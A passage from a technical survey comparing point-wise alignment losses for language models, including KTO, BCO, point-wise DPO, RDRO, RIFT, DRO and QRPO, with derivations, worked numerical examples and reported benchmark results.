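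DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, but its updates shrink once the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. The comparison therefore determines when DPO stops lowering the rejected response. A point-wise loss has no paired response to compare against, so it needs another way to decide when to stop.

The baseline is named after a 2019 method by Welleck and colleagues, which Ethayarajh and colleagues count among the first to align language models with a binary signal. The original loss is −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. Unlike the baseline, this loss has a lower bound, and its gradient with respect to the token's raw score is p, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. That may be why unlikelihood performed fairly well on toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments.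 However, the loss keeps lowering a token's probability until it is near zero, and when the rating applies to a whole response, it also penalises the ordinary words that good responses need.

### Where to put the zero

For a bad response, the classifier loss from the first section is −log σ(−h(y)). Its downward push on the log-probability also weakens as training proceeds, because the push has strength β · σ(h), which starts at β/2 and approaches zero as h becomes very negative. The loss compares the response's probability with the reference policy's probability for the same response, instead of with a rival response. Training aims to raise the probability of good responses above that reference value and lower the probability of bad ones below it.

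This is a poor place for the zero. In the running example with β = 1, raters approve of A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Each response's average loss, taken separately, is lowest when σ(h) equals its probability of approval. To reach all three minimums, the policy would have to give the responses probabilities of 1.80, 1.17 and 0.03, which is impossible because they add up to 3. With responses sampled from the reference policy, training settles at about 0.38, 0.60 and 0.03, which makes B the most likely response although A is better. If the loss used h + log 3 instead of h, the policy could reach all three minimums and would converge to 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

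The missing amount is the per-prompt offset β · log Z(x) from the first section. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, derive it in what they call point-wise DPO. They assume that a response with reward r receives a good rating with probability σ(r), and then replace r with its expression in terms of the optimal policy, as DPO does:

- good: −log σ(h(y) + β · log Z(x))
- bad: −log[1 − σ(h(y) + β · log Z(x))]

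The offset cancels in DPO, which compares two responses, but not when there is only one. Cai and colleagues give a gradient that contains only h, which puts the zero back at the reference policy.

Cai and colleagues were interested in data that pair-wise methods cannot use, such as a red-teaming dataset with one conversation per prompt. They point out that the gradients for good and bad responses are separate in point-wise DPO, so developers can treat the two groups differently. Their final method, ULMA, uses the ordinary SFT loss on good responses, which they assume are high-quality demonstrations. For bad responses, whose labels may be noisy, it keeps the loss tied to the reference policy. This also guards against overfitting to one bad response, which could make other bad responses more likely. They report that their methods beat DPO and reinforcement learning on three existing datasets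 and a new one.

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the zero point from the data. It subtracts a shift δ from every score h, where δ is the midpoint between the mean scores of good and bad responses. Each response is therefore compared with the rated responses as a group instead of with a paired response. The loss is −log σ(h − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − h) for a bad one.

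BCO's justification is a simple inequality. For any good response, any bad response and any δ,

−log σ(h(y_w) − h(y_l)) < −log σ(h(y_w) − δ) − log σ(δ − h(y_l))

The left side is the DPO loss on the pair, so a classifier with a low loss on single responses also has a low DPO loss on the pairs one could have formed from them. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two scores. With scores of 3 and 2, as in the first section's example, the DPO loss is 0.31, and the two classifier losses add up to 2.18 with δ = 0 and 0.95 with δ = 2.5. Shifting by δ corrects a drift that all scores share, but it can't correct for one prompt having better answers than another, because δ is the same for every prompt.

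### How KTO works

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) measures each response against a reference point that changes with the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge uncertain outcomes. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and become less sensitive to differences further from that point. In the theory's 1992 form, a typical person values a gain of z at z^0.88 and feels a loss of the same size 2.25 times as strongly. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so KTO instead uses the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions.

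Write z₀ for the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U for the weights on desirable and undesirable responses. The KTO loss is

- good: λ_D · [1 − σ(h(y) − β · z₀)]
- bad: λ_U · [1 − σ(β · z₀ − h(y))]

Each loss lies between zero and its weight, so a bad response can only ever contribute a limited amount.

The reference point, z₀, is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the policy. A response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above this average, so KTO compares each response with the policy's average instead of with a rival response. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages crude solutions. If training raises a good response's log-ratio by moving the whole policy away from the reference model, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the model has to learn what makes that response good.

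Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of three are 5, −1 and 2, then z₀ is 2. Training computes no gradient through z₀. The matching pairs would be less suitable because people have often picked those responses as clearly good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The whole batch also shares one z₀, so KTO, like BCO, does not correct for differences between prompts.

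The gradient of the loss on one response is the SFT gradient multiplied by

λ · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), where u = h(y) − β · z₀

with a sign that raises good responses and lowers bad ones. Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1, z₀ = 2, and a bad response has a log-ratio of 12. Then u = 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1 and σ(u) = 0.73, so KTO pushes the response's log-probability down with strength 0.1 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.020. The table compares this with the other penalties at several distances from the reference point.

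| Log-ratio of the bad response minus z₀ | Plain penalty | Logistic loss, −log σ(−u) | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| +10 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| −40 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A developer can rescale any column through the learning rate, so the important difference is how the push changes down each column. With both the logistic loss and KTO, the push on a bad response fades once the response is far below the reference point. But the logistic loss pushes hardest on a bad response that the policy strongly favours, while KTO barely pushes on it. KTO also barely pushes on a good response that is very unlikely under the policy.

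Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an example that contradicts the model so strongly may have the wrong label. They also acknowledge that some hard examples are correct and necessary, and that a model that skips them may underfit. In that case, they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. They expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

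The two weights, λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones, compensate for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the good responses is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With ten bad responses for every good one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest giving more weight to bad responses when avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic text.

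### What the 2024 experiments found

Before deriving KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four existing methods on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the responses that would have been the SFT targets. Conditional SFT, which marks every response "good" or "bad", did no better than DPO at any size and significantly worse at 13 billion parameters and above. SLiC, a pair-wise loss with a fixed margin, showed the same pattern.

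The fourth method, a simplified offline version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, is effectively a point-wise loss. It gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and stopped penalising a token once its probability had fallen to a quarter of its reference value. It matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. This result suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough and led to the development of KTO, which was not part of the comparison with conditional SFT.

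They then ran KTO on the same models, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and about as well as DPO on Pythia. Models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent entire conversations.

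The most detailed results come from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
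| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

With the straight line, the loss on bad responses becomes the plain penalty again, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard collapses. Replacing σ with log σ gives the logistic loss with KTO's reference point. That loss also fades for bad responses far below the reference point, yet it loses nearly all of KTO's lead on GSM8K. On this dataset, ignoring the examples that most strongly contradict the model seems to have mattered more than the moving reference point, whose removal lowered the score by only about four points. KTO did worse than DPO on TyDi QA, a set of questions in many languages, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

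KTO kept most of its lead in the row with one response per prompt, which used half the data. This suggests that the lead did not come mainly from seeing both responses in a preference pair. In a similar test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant conversations, KTO won 65.2 per cent of comparisons with the SFT targets when trained on all responses and 63.1 per cent when trained on one per prompt, against 60.0 per cent for DPO. The gap between full KTO and DPO was wider with human judges, at 72.9 against 62.1 per cent. With Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the good responses and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO. When they discarded the bad responses instead, KTO performed about as well as SFT, so the bad responses appear to account for most of its advantage.

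How KTO compares with DPO depends on the settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for both methods in most experiments, and later found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. The controlled comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues is a better guide to choosing between point-wise and pair-wise losses in general. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three code models with both methods and found that the methods scored within 2.4 percentage points of each other on all seven benchmarks.

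### When raters contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for KTO's results. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, a and b, and a share p > 1/2 of raters prefers a. If p^(1/β) · π_ref(a|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(b|x), b is still more likely than a under the optimal DPO policy. A KTO step with equal weights, by contrast, always raises the probability of a relative to b.

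For example, suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a to b, and the reference policy assigns probability 0.3 to a and 0.7 to b. DPO multiplies the reference odds of a by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1, the probability of a rises to 0.39, so b, the minority's choice, remains more likely.

The theorem compares the end point of DPO with the direction of a KTO step, which makes the comparison too favourable to KTO. DPO also moves towards a in this example, and at the usual β of 0.1 it would give it a probability of 0.96. The direction of KTO's step never changes, so with unlimited training the model would always answer a, whether 51 or 99 per cent of raters preferred it. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves note that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness. The logistic loss, by contrast, settles where σ(u) equals the share of good ratings, for a response considered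 separately.

### Which part of the response was bad?

A thumbs down and the resulting KTO penalty both apply to the whole response. If a program with one faulty function and three correct ones fails its tests, KTO makes all four functions less likely. Pairing the program with a better one would at least show where the two differ.

Nechnech and colleagues test each function in a program separately to find which ones are faulty. They had a strong code model split reference solutions into functions and write tests for each one. The model in training then filled in the function bodies, and the tests labelled each result as correct or faulty. Their loss adds a KTO term for each function to the KTO term for the whole program, so training can raise the probability of the correct functions in a failed program and lower only that of the faulty ones.

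To check the labels, they replaced the functions marked faulty in failing programs with the reference versions. This repaired 74.9 per cent of the programs, compared with 32.9 per cent when they replaced the same number of functions at random and 1.2 per cent when they replaced functions marked correct. The labels therefore identify the faults well, but the gains from training on them were small. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, the score on BigCodeBench Hard rose from 11.5 per cent with ordinary KTO to 12.8 per cent, or two more problems out of 148, and the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 11.6 to 12.7 per cent. Runs with three random seeds also favoured the function-level labels on both benchmarks.

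Training on labels from another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced a worse model. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1 per cent of the faulty functions but only 52.2 per cent of the correct ones, so training on its labels would have lowered the probability of nearly half the correct functions.

### Estimating a density ratio

KTO and point-wise DPO each rely on an assumption about how people judge responses. If that assumption is wrong, more data may not lead to the right policy. Density-ratio methods avoid such assumptions by comparing two distributions, p⁺ for responses that raters call good and p⁻ for those they call bad. These methods train the policy to match p⁺, and a method is called statistically consistent if the policy reaches p⁺ with enough data.

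The work on this approach that Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) build on in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* is direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki proposed in 2025. Both methods assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two distributions:

π_ref(y|x) = α · p⁺(y|x) + (1 − α) · p⁻(y|x)

Here α is the share of the reference policy's responses that raters would call good. This assumption takes the place of a rival response, because the bad responses can be inferred from the reference policy and the good responses.

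DDRO uses the policy to model the ratio p⁻/p⁺. In the running example, where α is 0.56, this ratio is about 11 for C. It is infinite for a response that no rater ever approves. Such large ratios make the gradients spike. DDRO controls the spikes by passing each term of its loss through another function, but according to Takahashi and colleagues, the proof of consistency no longer holds for the altered loss.

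Their own method, RDRO, models p⁺/π_ref instead. This ratio can never exceed 1/α, because good responses make up a share α of the reference policy's output. Write t for the log-ratio, without β. The loss is

- good: (1 + α) · log(1 + exp(t)) − t
- bad: (1 − α) · log(1 + exp(t))

The loss on a bad response cannot fall below zero. It pushes the response's probability down with strength (1 − α) · σ(t), which shrinks as the response becomes less likely. The loss on a good response stops raising its probability once the response is 1/α times as likely as under the reference, or 1.79 times with α = 0.56. A smaller α lets the policy move further from the reference, so α, like β, controls how far the policy moves.

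Takahashi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√N + 1/√M for N good and M bad responses if the model is flexible enough to represent p⁺. The corresponding bound for DDRO divides by the square of the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any good response, so it is extremely large for real text. The new bound avoids this, but the error it bounds is the squared difference between two probabilities. For responses of hundreds of tokens, both probabilities are tiny, so the difference is close to zero even for a poor policy.

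SFT on the good responses also converges to the target p⁺, so with unlimited data, plain SFT would be consistent in the same sense without using the bad responses. The bad responses can make the estimate more accurate when data are limited. However, the method relies on the mixture assumption with one α for all prompts, although a model answers some questions well far more often than others. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that the results change little with α.

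In their experiments on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the choice of loss mattered most for the largest model and for a dataset with one rated response per prompt. On that dataset, Llama-8B reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 9.3 per cent with KTO, 15.7 with DDRO and 17.3 with RDRO. On a dataset with a good and a bad response to every prompt, it reached 13.9 with KTO, 17.3 with DDRO and 17.1 with RDRO, and 16.0 with DPO, which used the same responses as pairs. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO reached 12.4, well above the best point-wise result of 8.8. KTO may have been at a disadvantage, because all the point-wise methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

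### RIFT and negative weights

A simpler option returns to reward weighting and allows the weight to be negative. The loss −r · log π(y|x) with a negative r is the plain penalty again, so Liu and colleagues change only that half of it. Their reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT) uses

- good (r > 0): −r · log π(y|x)
- bad (r < 0): −r · π(y|x)

The second term lies between zero and |r|. It comes from approximating log π by π − 1, which is accurate only for probabilities near 1. Liu and colleagues chose this approximation because its slope is constant and so stays bounded as π approaches zero. RIFT has no reference policy, no moving reference point and no estimate of the offset. It replaces the rival response with only a fixed reward of zero, which separates good responses from bad, and a penalty that falls to zero as π does.

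The gradient of the second term is the plain penalty's gradient multiplied by |r| · π(y|x). For a whole response of hundreds of tokens, this factor is practically zero. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they weighted SFT by the probability of the whole response. The penalty can have a real effect only if π is the probability of a single token or an average over tokens. It then lowers the probability of tokens that the model writes confidently in its wrong answers and barely changes the probability of unlikely ones.

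Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 competition problems. In a second set of experiments, they did the same for 4,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. They gave each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong answer a reward of −0.2. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) used only the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

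| Model and training problems | Before training | RFT | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, competition | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, competition | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

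RIFT led in every row, usually by two to four points over RFT. Its 11.4-point lead in the first row looks like an exception, since RFT did much better with the same model on the other problems. With that model on the competition problems, KTO scored 35.8, close to RIFT's 37.0, but it needed 43 gigabytes of memory compared with RIFT's 20 because it keeps the reference policy loaded.

The methods in these comparisons differ in more than their loss. RFT used five times RIFT's learning rate, which might have damaged models that were already good at mathematics. Each DPO pair contained one of the model's answers and the dataset's own solution, and the model's answer was preferred if it was correct, so many of the "rejected" responses were correct solutions.

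When the reward for wrong answers was changed from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8, the average stayed between 36.8 and 37.5, well within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the results would look the same if the penalty had very little effect. A run at the same learning rate with the reward for wrong answers set to zero would distinguish these explanations. They also found that RIFT's lead over RFT on the competition problems was largest for the model that most often gave both correct and wrong answers to the same problem. If that pattern holds, a bad response is most useful to a point-wise loss when the data contain a good response to the same prompt, even though the loss never compares them. All the wrong answers came from the model before training, whereas online methods keep collecting new ones as the model changes.

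## Can a model be fitted directly to an absolute score?

RIFT and reward weighting use a score to set how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Regression uses the score as a target, and training adjusts the policy until each response's log-ratio matches its score. Every response, good or bad, therefore has a log-ratio at which training should stop raising or lowering its probability.

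At the KL-regularised optimum, h(y) = r(x,y) − β · log Z(x), where h(y) is β times the log-ratio, as in the derivation of DPO. The natural loss for one rated response is therefore (r(x,y) − β · log Z(x) − h(y))². A developer can compute everything in this loss except Z(x).

### Why one score is not enough

The offset β · log Z(x) is the reward at which a response should keep its reference probability. In the running example with β = 0.2, it is 0.71, so B, with a reward of 0.7, should become slightly less likely. If A's reward were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the offset would fall to 0.57 and B should become 1.9 times as likely, even though its own reward is the same. So even the direction of the update for a response scored 0.7 depends on how good the other responses to the prompt are.

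Leaving the offset out does not help. All three rewards are positive, so the loss would push the policy to make A 90 times, B 33 times and C 1.6 times as likely as under the reference policy, which no policy can do. Trained on samples from the reference policy, the model would settle at probabilities of about 0.29, 0.58 and 0.13, compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.01 at the true optimum.

A model that only scores responses can be fitted directly to absolute scores, because its outputs need not add up to one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) train a small network to pick the best of a language model's candidate answers. They rescale the scores within each prompt and fit the network to them by ordinary regression. Pair-wise and list-wise losses performed about as well.

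Two responses to the same prompt share the offset, so it disappears when one subtracts their equations. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits what remains:

([h(y₁) − h(y₂)] − [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])²

REBEL is the relative counterpart of point-wise regression. Its target is the difference between two responses' rewards, which is 0.2 for A and B. Unlike DPO, it uses the size of that difference, but it still needs two scored responses to each prompt, so it can't learn from a single thumbs up.

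Another option is to estimate the offset by sampling, since Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. But a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate this average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate the error for normally distributed rewards. With a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would require more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. The number is so large because the standard deviation is ten times β. If the standard deviation were also 0.1, the same formula would give an offset error of only about 0.04 after ten samples. Sampling fails when β is small compared with the spread of the rewards, which is when the policy is supposed to change most.

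### DRO learns the offset

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network V to predict the offset from the prompt alone. The loss for one rated response is

½ · (r(x,y) − V(x) − h(y))²

and training adjusts the policy and V together. For thumbs-up data, r can be 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down.

For a given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − h over the responses to the prompt. In the running example, h is zero at the start, so V begins at the average rating, 0.56. A thumbs up then raises a response with strength 0.44, and a thumbs down lowers one with strength 0.56. A badly rated response therefore gets a negative gradient even without a better response to compare it with. By the end of training, V should reach 0.71, the true offset.

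Richemond and colleagues prove that this works if the data cover every response the reference policy can produce. The loss is zero only if π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − V)/β) for every response. Since the probabilities must add up to one, V(x) must equal β · log Z(x). The policy and V therefore need no explicit link during training.

User feedback falls far short of this condition because it usually contains one response per prompt. A large enough V could memorise the rating of each training prompt. Setting V(x) = r and leaving the policy unchanged would then give zero loss, and the model would learn nothing. DRO therefore relies on V generalising, so that it predicts the rating people would give a typical answer to a prompt rather than reproducing the rating in the data.

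Errors in V also do more harm here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which subtracts a similar estimate of the average reward only to reduce noise. When responses come from the current policy, adding the same amount to every response's reward does not change the average policy update. This is not true of fixed responses, so an error in V pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities by an expression proportional to the error in V divided by β, so a small β magnifies errors in V.

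The DRO paper reports that DRO significantly outperformed KTO, which uses one reference point for a whole batch of prompts, on UltraFeedback. The models were small T5 encoder-decoders, an older design, with at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to current chat models.

Later methods try to avoid training two networks at once. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) removes V, arguing that this joint training is often unstable, especially when the data come from a different distribution than the policy's own responses. A*-PO (Brantley and colleagues, 2025) splits the regression into two stages. The original second stage is online, but *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses an offline version of A*-PO as a baseline.

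### QRPO changes the reward so that the offset is known

In quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues replace the given reward with one whose offset they can calculate, rather than estimating the offset for the original reward. The new reward is the response's quantile q(x,y), the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher.

The calculation works because Z(x) depends only on how the rewards of the reference policy's responses are distributed. For raw rewards this distribution differs from prompt to prompt. For quantiles it is always the same if ties are rare. A tenth of the responses are in the top tenth, a tenth are in the next tenth, and so on, which makes the quantiles uniform between 0 and 1. The average of exp(q/β) is then a simple integral:

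Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

Z is the same for every prompt. The QRPO loss is (q(x,y) − β · log Z − h(y))², and only the policy has to be learned.

At β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77. A response that scores better than 77 per cent of the reference policy's responses should therefore keep its probability, and only higher-scoring responses should gain. For a response at 0.95, the target log-ratio is (0.95 − 0.77)/0.1, or about 1.8, which makes it about six times as likely as under the reference policy.

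| Quantile among reference responses | Target for h | Change in probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.67 | about 800 times less likely |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 15 times less likely |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | unchanged |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 6 times as likely |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times as likely |

At this optimum, no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was before training. With β = 0.1, 63 per cent of the policy's responses would come from the top tenth as ranked before training. Matrenok and colleagues note that for small β the optimum is close to best-of-n selection with n = 1/β + 1. For β = 0.1 that is best of eleven, which would take 69 per cent of its responses from the same top tenth.

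QRPO is point-wise because its loss uses one response at a time, but the rating in that loss is relative. It is a quantile, the chance that a response scores at least as well as one drawn from the reference policy, much like the average chance of winning in the analysis of winner-only training. Inflated ratings across all of a prompt's responses therefore cause no trouble. Using quantiles also discards the size of the gaps between rewards, as DPO does.

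Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform reward distribution may not suit every task. They allow any increasing function f of the quantile as the reward, as long as the new normaliser, the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, is finite. One choice of f gives the rewards a normal distribution. However, a fixed f gives every prompt the same distribution, so it can't restore information about how much the answers to each prompt differ. In preliminary tests, the logarithm, which reproduces best-of-n exactly, did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

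### How QRPO compares with DPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three pair-wise methods: DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO compares length-normalised log-probabilities and uses no reference policy. For chat, they trained two models that had been through SFT on instructions but, as far as they could tell, no reinforcement learning. The datasets were UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. The responses in Magpie-Air come from a stronger model than either starting model. A single reward model, ArmoRM, provided the rewards for QRPO and REBEL and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO.

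Each method got the same tuning budget of three learning rates, three values of β and six ways of preparing the data, for 225 trained models per method. The researchers chose the best version on one set of prompts and tested it on another. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
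|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 23.0 | 9.8 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO clearly outperformed DPO with Llama on UltraFeedback, but its lead over SimPO was small throughout. The three methods tied with Mistral on UltraFeedback. SFT on the preferred responses made the models worse in three of the four columns.

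The other task was LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases a solution passes. This reward is already an absolute score and involves no human judgement. The starting model generated 20 solutions to each problem. DPO, SimPO and REBEL used ten random pairs of these solutions, while QRPO used each solution separately.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
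| Starting model | 20.9% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but this could partly be chance, because the test set has just over a hundred problems and Matrenok and colleagues repeated the evaluation but not the training. The poor result for SFT is also little evidence about filtering a model's own samples, because the correct solutions came from the dataset.

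Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's advantage to the extra information in an absolute reward, which is lost when rewards are converted to preferences. The LeetCode results fit this explanation poorly. REBEL did worse than DPO there, even though it keeps the size of the reward gaps and cancels the offset exactly. QRPO did best while keeping only each solution's rank among the reference samples.

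### Training far from the break-even point

A second argument for QRPO is that its fixed target for each response should prevent the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. Matrenok and colleagues tested this on preference pairs whose preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and whose rejected responses averaged 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the break-even quantile is 0.77, training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended.

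Matrenok and colleagues trained their best chat models with β = 0.0003. The break-even point rises to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and to above 0.99 at β = 0.001, so almost every response in the data falls below it. With β between 0.0001 and 0.01, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely. The model improved only because it generalised from lowering the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones. Performance rose quickly at first and then fell sharply. Matrenok and colleagues consider such low values risky for a model that must do many different tasks, because damage outside the training data can go unnoticed. They recommend several rounds with a larger β instead.

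The Magpie-Air runs made this regime more extreme by using only one reference response per prompt. The estimated quantile was therefore 1 if the training response scored at least as well as the reference (a winner) and 0 otherwise (a loser). At β = 0.0003, the target for h is about +0.002 for a winner and −0.998 for a loser, so at the start of training the loss pushes losers down about 400 times as hard as it pushes winners up. The push on losers would stop at a log-ratio of about −3,300, but training never comes near that value. In this setting QRPO works mainly as a penalty on responses that lost a comparison.

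### Length bias

Preference training tends to make answers longer, partly because raters and reward models often favour long answers. Matrenok and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the length of a trained model's responses with their log-ratios. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher log-ratios after DPO and SimPO but showed no such trend after QRPO or REBEL. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but the link between length and log-ratio was just as strong.

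They conjecture that the reward model matters. ArmoRM was trained with a correction for length, which may be lost when developers reduce its scores to a verdict on which response is better. REBEL is pair-wise and shows no trend either, so the point-wise loss is evidently not what removes the bias. The conjecture also doesn't fully explain the result, because with one reference sample QRPO's labels on Magpie-Air were 0 or 1 and so had lost the size of the scores too.

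QRPO did not always produce short answers. On UltraFeedback, its Llama model won 65.6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons before the adjustment for length and 49.8 per cent after it. A drop this large suggests that part of the model's success came from longer answers.

### Extra samples and tied scores

QRPO needs scored reference responses to every training prompt. Developers can generate these responses in advance and reuse them as training data, but a dataset of single thumbs-up ratings is not enough on its own, because the new responses must also be rated. In practice, this requires a reward model or an automatic check.

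More samples give a more accurate quantile. With ten, the standard error for a response near the median is 0.16. At β = 0.1, an error of that size shifts the target log-ratio by 1.6, or a factor of five in probability, although such errors partly average out over many prompts. In the experiments, extra samples helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy itself. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were nearly enough, because most of the responses beat the reference policy's own. Responses better than anything the reference policy writes all have a quantile of 1, so QRPO treats them as equally good until developers update the reference policy.

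Ties cause a more basic problem because they make the quantiles non-uniform. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. With β = 0.1 and the standard Z, their target probabilities would be 2.0, 0.68 and 0.003, which add up to 2.7 instead of 1.

Pass-or-fail rewards are worse still. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. A wrong answer scores at least as high as the 90 per cent of responses that fail, so its quantile is 0.9. This is above the break-even point of 0.77, so QRPO would make the wrong answer more likely. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a corrected normaliser that uses the estimated frequency of each value. The correction would make a wrong answer to this problem 15 per cent less likely and a correct one 2.3 times as likely. They did not test this version, and on LeetCode,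 partly to avoid the problem, they used the share of tests passed as the reward. The correction also brings back a separate offset for each prompt, which developers must estimate from samples.

### QRPO in a large model

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a set of open multilingual models from Switzerland, describes using QRPO at a much larger scale. The developers generated ten reference responses per prompt and trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In their tests, QRPO and DPO performed about equally well on the 8B model, and QRPO did better on the 70B model. This is useful evidence from a second team, but it is not fully independent because both projects belong to the Swiss AI Initiative.

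For most prompts, a reward model supplied the scores. For politically or morally controversial ones, the developers had another language model rate how well each response followed a written charter, from 1 to 9. They averaged the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that model gave it. This produces a nearly continuous score, which avoids most ties.

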